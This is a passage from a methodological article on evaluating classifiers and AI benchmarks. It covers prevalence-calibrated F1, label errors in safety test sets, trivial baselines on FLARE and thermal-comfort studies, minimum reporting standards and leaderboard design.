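The factor c scales the false positives to the number expected at the reference prevalence. If π₀ equals π, c is 1 and the result is the ordinary F1. Using the same π₀ for several test sets helps because "always positive" then has the same calibrated F1 on all of them.

Like the formula for precision at a base rate, this formula assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate would stay the same at the new prevalence. To check it, we can use Majhi and colleagues' jailbreak test with 97% malicious prompts to predict F1 on their other test, which has 53%. For this prediction, c is about 27.8.

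| Classifier | F1 at 97% malicious | Predicted F1 at 53% | Actual F1 at 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.984 | 0.697 | 0.703 |
| Mamba | 0.981 | 0.833 | 0.960 |

The prediction is almost right for PromptGuard, which flagged nearly everything on both tests, but much too low for Mamba. Chance errors in the false-alarm rate, which was measured on only 100 benign prompts, could put the prediction anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.86, but not at 0.96. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the prompts, which adjusting for prevalence can't correct.

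Siblini and colleagues advise choosing a realistic π₀, such as the average prevalence in past data or, to plan for the worst case, the lowest prevalence users might face. Choosing 0.5 out of habit can change which model ranks first. On four data sets with less than 1% positives, model rankings from metrics calibrated to 0.5 were closer to those from the ROC area than to those from the original metrics.

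Calibration also doesn't remove noise. In a simulation by Jørgensen and Hansen, calibrated F1 varied widely when there were only a few dozen positives, and they ignored labels with fewer than 50 positives. Calibration doesn't help with a rare subgroup either. The keyword rule on set C has no false positives for c to rescale, so its calibrated F1 is 0.990 at every prevalence.

### When wrong labels look like hard cases

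Label errors do the most damage when hard cases are rare. Suppose annotators mislabelled 100 ordinary messages as spam, so that only 4,900 of the 5,000 spam labels in a test set are correct. A perfect filter would let those 100 messages through, and the evaluator would count them as misses. Its F1 would be 0.990, the same as the keyword rule's on a correctly labelled set C, so nobody could tell the two filters apart from the score alone.

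Collecting the keyword rule's failures doesn't solve this, because they include the mislabelled messages along with the disguised ones. If 2% of the messages labelled as spam are disguised spam, a perfect filter gets the following scores on the resulting "hard" set.

| Share of spam labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a perfect filter on the "hard" set | 95% | 80% | 67% | 50% |

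Real safety benchmarks may have this problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the company Astroware reviewed 1,420 apparent failures on English benchmarks by its filter for harmful prompts. The company judged that the label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%), the filter was wrong in 648 (45.6%) and 41 (2.9%) were ambiguous. It considered 77% of the apparent misses mislabelled, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels raised the smaller model's F1 from 0.909 to 0.953.

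Some of these corrections are easy to accept. For example, one benchmark prompt labelled harmful was a request for a joke about men. However, the developers were reviewing their own model's failures and judged them by the same written policy they had used to create its training data. A label they considered wrong may therefore reflect a different policy rather than an error.

*HaloGuard 1.0* also reviewed only the prompts on which the filter and the label disagreed. This raises the score of any method, even random guessing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a filter answers by flipping a coin. It agrees with about 500 of the labels, including 25 of the wrong ones. Reviewing the disagreements corrects the other 25 wrong labels in the filter's favour, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 52.5%. The 25 wrong labels it matched still count as correct answers. The paper calls its corrected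 scores a conservative lower bound, but that would be justified only if the labels were right wherever the filter agreed with them.

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference, says it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. A better example is the *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections. The researchers retested samples with conflicting results and published the findings but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

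A fair review would include a random sample of the items where the filter and the labels agree, and the reviewers would not know the filter's answers. If there are only a few hundred hard cases, several people can relabel every one. Items they still disagree on after discussion are better scored separately, because a filter's answer to them can't be clearly right or wrong.

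## Report the result so that a trivial baseline is visible

A designer who has calculated the floor, tested the metric and collected enough hard cases can still mislead readers by publishing only an F1 score. Without the class counts and baselines, readers can't check whether the score reflects skill. Two audits from late 2026 found papers that had left out the comparison with trivial methods and whose published scores were no better than those methods achieved.

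### Nine identical scores on a financial benchmark

FLARE is a collection of financial tasks for testing language models. In its Headlines task, a model answers a yes-or-no question about a news headline, such as whether the headline reports a rising price. The scoring code counts an output as "Yes" only if it is exactly that word, ignoring spaces and line breaks at either end. It counts everything else as "No", including "Yes" repeated on two lines.

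Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026) calculated in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* that a model that never outputs an exact "Yes" scores 0.5995. Of the 34 published Headlines scores, nine are exactly 0.5995. Another ten are rounded to 0.6, so some of those models may also never have output an exact "Yes".

Cao and colleagues ran five of the nine models themselves, and none gave an exact "Yes" in 20,547 answers. DeepSeek-V3, one of the other four, had the highest balanced accuracy in the R-Judge audit. Its Headlines score probably reflects the format of its answers more than its ability.

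Formatting isn't the whole explanation, though. When the auditors kept only the first line of each output, accuracy rose to 0.76 and 0.71 for two of the five models and fell for the other three. A trivial method that always gives the usual answer to each question has an accuracy of 0.83.

### Each question type needs its own floor

Headlines has nine types of question, with 2,283 items each. The right answer is "No" for 68% of all items, but usually "Yes" for two of the types. Every prompt states its question, so a trivial method can ignore the headline and give the usual answer to that question.

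FLARE calculates a weighted F1 for each question type and averages the nine results. If the usual answer is right for a share m of the items, its class has an F1 of 2m / (1 + m) and the other class has an F1 of 0. The weighted F1 is therefore

m × 2m / (1 + m) = 2m² / (1 + m)

The audit gives the share for each type, and its averages show which answer is the usual one.

| Question type | Usual answer | Share | Always "No" | Usual answer to each type |
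|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price or not | Yes | 0.852 | 0.038 | 0.784 |
| Direction up | No | 0.589 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| Direction down | No | 0.630 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Direction constant | No | 0.955 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Past price | Yes | 0.813 | 0.059 | 0.730 |
| Future price | No | 0.962 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Past news | No | 0.859 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Future news | No | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Asset comparison | No | 0.804 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
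| Average | | | 0.600 | 0.757 |

A rule that never reads a headline scores 0.757, so a model that scored 0.70 would be worse than the rule but would look clearly better than the pooled baseline of 0.600. Only four of the 34 published scores are above 0.757. FinMA-7B scores 0.97 and GPT-4 scores 0.86, while Gemini and ChatGPT are barely above the rule, at 0.78 and 0.77. FinMA-7B's developers trained it on financial data they built alongside the benchmark, so it may have learned the subject, the answer format or both, and we can't tell which from the score.

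A model that scores below 0.757 may still have skill, because the trivial rule takes the usual answers from the test labels, and a model new to the task doesn't have that information. Qwen2.5-7B, which has a published score of 0.749, may well interpret many of the headlines correctly, but the score alone is not evidence that it does.

### Outputs without an answer can also score at the floor

In another FLARE task, models classify loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Of the 200 applicants, 66% are good risks. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 named neither option in any of its 200 outputs. The task's scoring code fills in "good" when it finds no answer. It did so 199 times, and the model's accuracy came out at 0.66. Hermes-3 answered every question but scored about 0.35, so a ranking by accuracy puts it below a model that never answered.

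*Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a similar failure on ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic text. The scoring code looked for the two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. On most items it found neither and defaulted to the majority class. The paper recommends reporting, for each model and test, the share of outputs from which an answer could be read. It warns that when this share is below 95%, the measurements reflect the rule for finding answers rather than the model.

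The rule for extracting an answer from a model's longer output can also decide whether the model appears to beat a trivial baseline. On a FLARE task about the sentiment of financial sentences, the same outputs from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had an accuracy of 0.39 under FLARE's rule and 0.81 under the rule of a widely used evaluation program. The constant baseline scores 0.59.

### Trivial predictors of thermal comfort

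Cohort comfort models use data from similar people to predict whether a person in a building would prefer to be cooler, warmer or neither. The study that introduced them reported median micro F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.72. It compared the models with a general model trained on everyone's data but not with a trivial baseline.

In *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on one of its two original data sets (20 participants) and on a new one (72 participants). The table gives median scores per person on the original data.

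| Method | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the person's own data | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| The person's own most common answer | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Best cohort model using some of the person's answers | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Most common answer among other people | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Random answers at the person's estimated rates | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Best cohort model using only a questionnaire | 0.58 | 0.29 |
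| General model | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The general model has a lower micro F1 than either constant baseline, so beating it is weak evidence that cohort models work. The best cohort model beats always predicting the most common answer among other people, but not always predicting the person's own most common answer. The comparison with the person's own most common answer is somewhat unfair, because that baseline requires more data about the person than the cohort model does. On the new data, all the main methods had a median micro F1 between 0.71 and 0.78, and a constant answer scored about 0.75.

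Hirsch and colleagues also report that the cohort models' macro F1 is below the 0.33 expected from random guessing. The 0.33 figure assumes three equally common classes, but in the original data 57% of answers were "no change", 38% "warmer" and 6% "cooler". With those shares, random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.29 on the pooled answers, so the cohort models are close to chance on this metric, not clearly below it.

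A confusion matrix would have revealed the problem earlier. One participant answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. The model trained on that person's data was right 224 times, an accuracy of 97.0%, but it got all six other answers wrong. Always predicting "no change" would have been right 225 times.

### A minimum report

The following items let a reader compare a two-class result with trivial baselines. A test with more classes needs the full confusion matrix, and a test with several question types needs the counts and baselines for each type.

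| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| TP, FP, FN and TN | Readers can use them to calculate any metric that depends on yes-or-no labels, including those the author left out. |
| Prevalence in the test set and, if known, in real use | The F1 of "always positive" depends on the first, and the precision users will experience depends on the second. |
| Which class is positive | The same decisions can have an F1 of 0.974 or 0.275 depending on this choice, as on set B. |
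| Averaging method, with its formula | Micro F1 can be accuracy under another name, and two different formulas share the name macro F1. |
| How the author chose the threshold, and on which data | A threshold tuned on the test set inflates the score, and one tuned for F1 can make a weak model flag nearly everything. |
| Score of the best constant baseline | It shows what a method can score without looking at the items. |
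| Score and description of a skipping baseline | It shows how much of the score comes from easy cases. |
| Separate scores on hard and easy cases, with the number of items and an interval for each | An overall F1 can be precise even when the test set has too few hard cases to measure performance on them. |
| Share of unparseable outputs, and how the code scores them | A default answer can give a model credit for questions it never answered. |

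An author who trained several versions of a system should also say how many, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

When many outputs can't be parsed, it helps to report the score under more than one way of counting them. In their audit, Wang and colleagues did this for InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey instructions hidden in the data they read. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models, so the researchers calculated each score twice, first counting every invalid output as safe and then counting every one as a successful attack.

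Failed runs also need careful reporting. In the study of automatically written baselines by Ellington and colleagues, 23 of 180 attempts produced no usable predictions. Leaving them out gives a mean baseline strength of 85.7%, and counting them as 0 gives 79.6%. The median is 95.5% either way. Publishing both means with the median lets readers see that the failures affect only the mean.

### The same F1 with and without the report

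On set C, the new filter catches 40 of the 100 disguised spam messages and gets everything else right. An abstract might say only that it "achieves an F1 of 0.994". The full report fits in a short table.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive class and prevalence | Spam, 5,000 of 10,000 messages (0.50) |
| Confusion counts | TP = 4,940, FP = 0, FN = 60, TN = 5,000 |
| F1 | 0.994 for the spam class, with no averaging |
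| Threshold | Chosen on separate messages to maximise F1 |
| Constant baseline | "Always spam", F1 = 0.667 |
| Skipping baseline | Keyword rule, F1 = 0.990 |
| Disguised spam | 40 of 100 caught (95% interval 31% to 50%) |
| Obvious spam | 4,900 of 4,900 caught (99.9% to 100%) |
| Ordinary mail | 5,000 of 5,000 passed (99.9% to 100%) |
| Unparseable outputs | 0 of 10,000 |

A reader can draw very different conclusions from the two versions.

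| Question | From the F1 alone | From the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Is the filter better than flagging everything? | Unknown, since flagging everything scores 0.995 on set B | Yes, 0.994 against 0.667 |
| Is it better than the keyword rule? | Unknown | Yes, it catches 40 more messages and makes no new errors |
| Does it block ordinary mail? | Unknown | Not on this test, and probably less than 0.1% of similar mail |
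| How much disguised spam gets through? | Unknown | 60%, or plausibly 50% to 69% |
| What would F1 be if half of all spam were disguised? | Unknown | About 0.82, against 0.667 for the keyword rule |

Readers couldn't tell from the F1 which errors the filter makes, even if they knew that set C has 5,000 messages of each kind. A filter that catches all the spam but blocks 60 ordinary messages also has an F1 of 0.994. Many readers would take the score to mean that the problem is almost solved. The full report shows that the filter is a useful improvement on the keyword rule but still lets through more than half of the disguised spam.

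### What existing checklists ask for

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for tests of AI agents, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. One of the 13 items in its reporting section is to report results from non-AI baselines, such as human experts, and another is to report results from trivial agents.

The second item comes from a problem with τ-bench, which tests agents on tasks such as changing airline bookings. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, so its success rate is 38%, higher than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o.

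Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Six reported a non-AI baseline, but only GAIA got credit for a trivial agent, and that was generous because the agent was a search engine. Only MLE-bench reported statistical significance.

A later paper, *Automating ML for Science* (2026), reports how it meets each part of the checklist. It studies agents that try to improve scientific models, and compares them with the published methods and with a baseline that only tunes a model's settings. It lists the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. The tuning baseline serves a similar purpose to a skipping baseline because it shows how much improvement is possible without new ideas.

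*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a broader review that gives less attention to trivial methods. In it, 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks, and the findings led to eight recommendations with checklists. Several checklist items match the minimum report, including uncertainty estimates for the main scores, separate scores for the parts of a skill, and checks on the code that extracts answers. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. No checklist includes a constant or skipping baseline.

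Bean and colleagues used a language model to screen articles for their review. Their main text reports an F1 of 84% on 50 articles that people had labelled, but doesn't give the share of those articles that were relevant. If the share was about 24%, the proportion of all articles that passed the screening, then accepting every article would have an F1 of only 38.5%, and the model was clearly useful. If the share was above 72%, accepting every article would have done at least as well as the model. The first case is more likely, but readers can't confirm it from the main text.

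Neither checklist has an item for the class counts or for which class is positive. Both cover many kinds of benchmark, and these items would often be irrelevant to those scored by a simple success rate. The minimum report therefore supplements the checklists for tests that use F1 or similar metrics. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing a completed checklist as an appendix with a reason for each skipped item, which would also work for the minimum report.

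Official guidance is at an early stage. When NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide in early 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results.

### Leaderboards and the need for one number

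A fixed headline metric is worth keeping. A leaderboard can't sort systems by a table of ten items, and developers choosing among dozens of models want a ranking. A fixed metric also limits an author's freedom to emphasize the most flattering of many numbers.

A leaderboard can rank by one number and still show how a trivial baseline scores, most easily by listing the baseline as if it were another system. In the published Headlines results, the rule that gives the usual answer to each question would have ranked fifth of 35, with 30 models visibly below it.

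Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard has used two such approaches. The first version showed raw scores and included a row called "baseline", according to a maintainer's reply to Abulaphia's question, *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*. The second version, announced in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, rescales scores so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect system gets 100. When parts of a test have different numbers of options, the leaderboard rescales each part separately, then averages the results.

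This is better than averaging raw scores, but it has two weaknesses. First, the baseline assumes that every option is equally likely to be right. If "A" were correct for 70% of the questions in a two-option test, always answering "A" would get 40 points out of 100. Second, any score below random guessing becomes 0, according to Hugging Face's *Raw results to normalized results*. A guesser's lucky results then raise its average while its unlucky ones don't lower it, and readers can't see which models did worse than chance. Using the score of the best constant answer as the baseline and allowing negative scores would fix both problems.

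Reporting the trivial baseline's F1 is not enough when that score is already close to the maximum, as on set C. In that case, it is better to rank systems by recall on the disguised messages, or by F1 rescaled against the keyword rule, as long as the leaderboard also shows the false-alarm rate.

The ranking can also show uncertainty. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) ranks models by raw score but prints an adjusted score, a range of plausible ranks and a tier beside each model.

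The way a leaderboard combines several tests also affects how easily someone can manipulate the ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculated how many of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge test, a developer would have to rig to put a given model first. The median was 16 subjects when the leaderboard ranked models by average score and 44.5 when it ranked them by the average share of other models they beat.

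*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models' advice to operators of industrial plants, goes further. A recommendation that fails any of the basic safety checks gets no overall score, so strengths elsewhere can't compensate for the failure. A leaderboard could similarly leave systems that score below the floor unranked. On R-Judge, however, such a rule based on F1 would have excluded some models with real skill. The rule is fair only if the metric places systems with some skill above the floor, as balanced accuracy does in this case.
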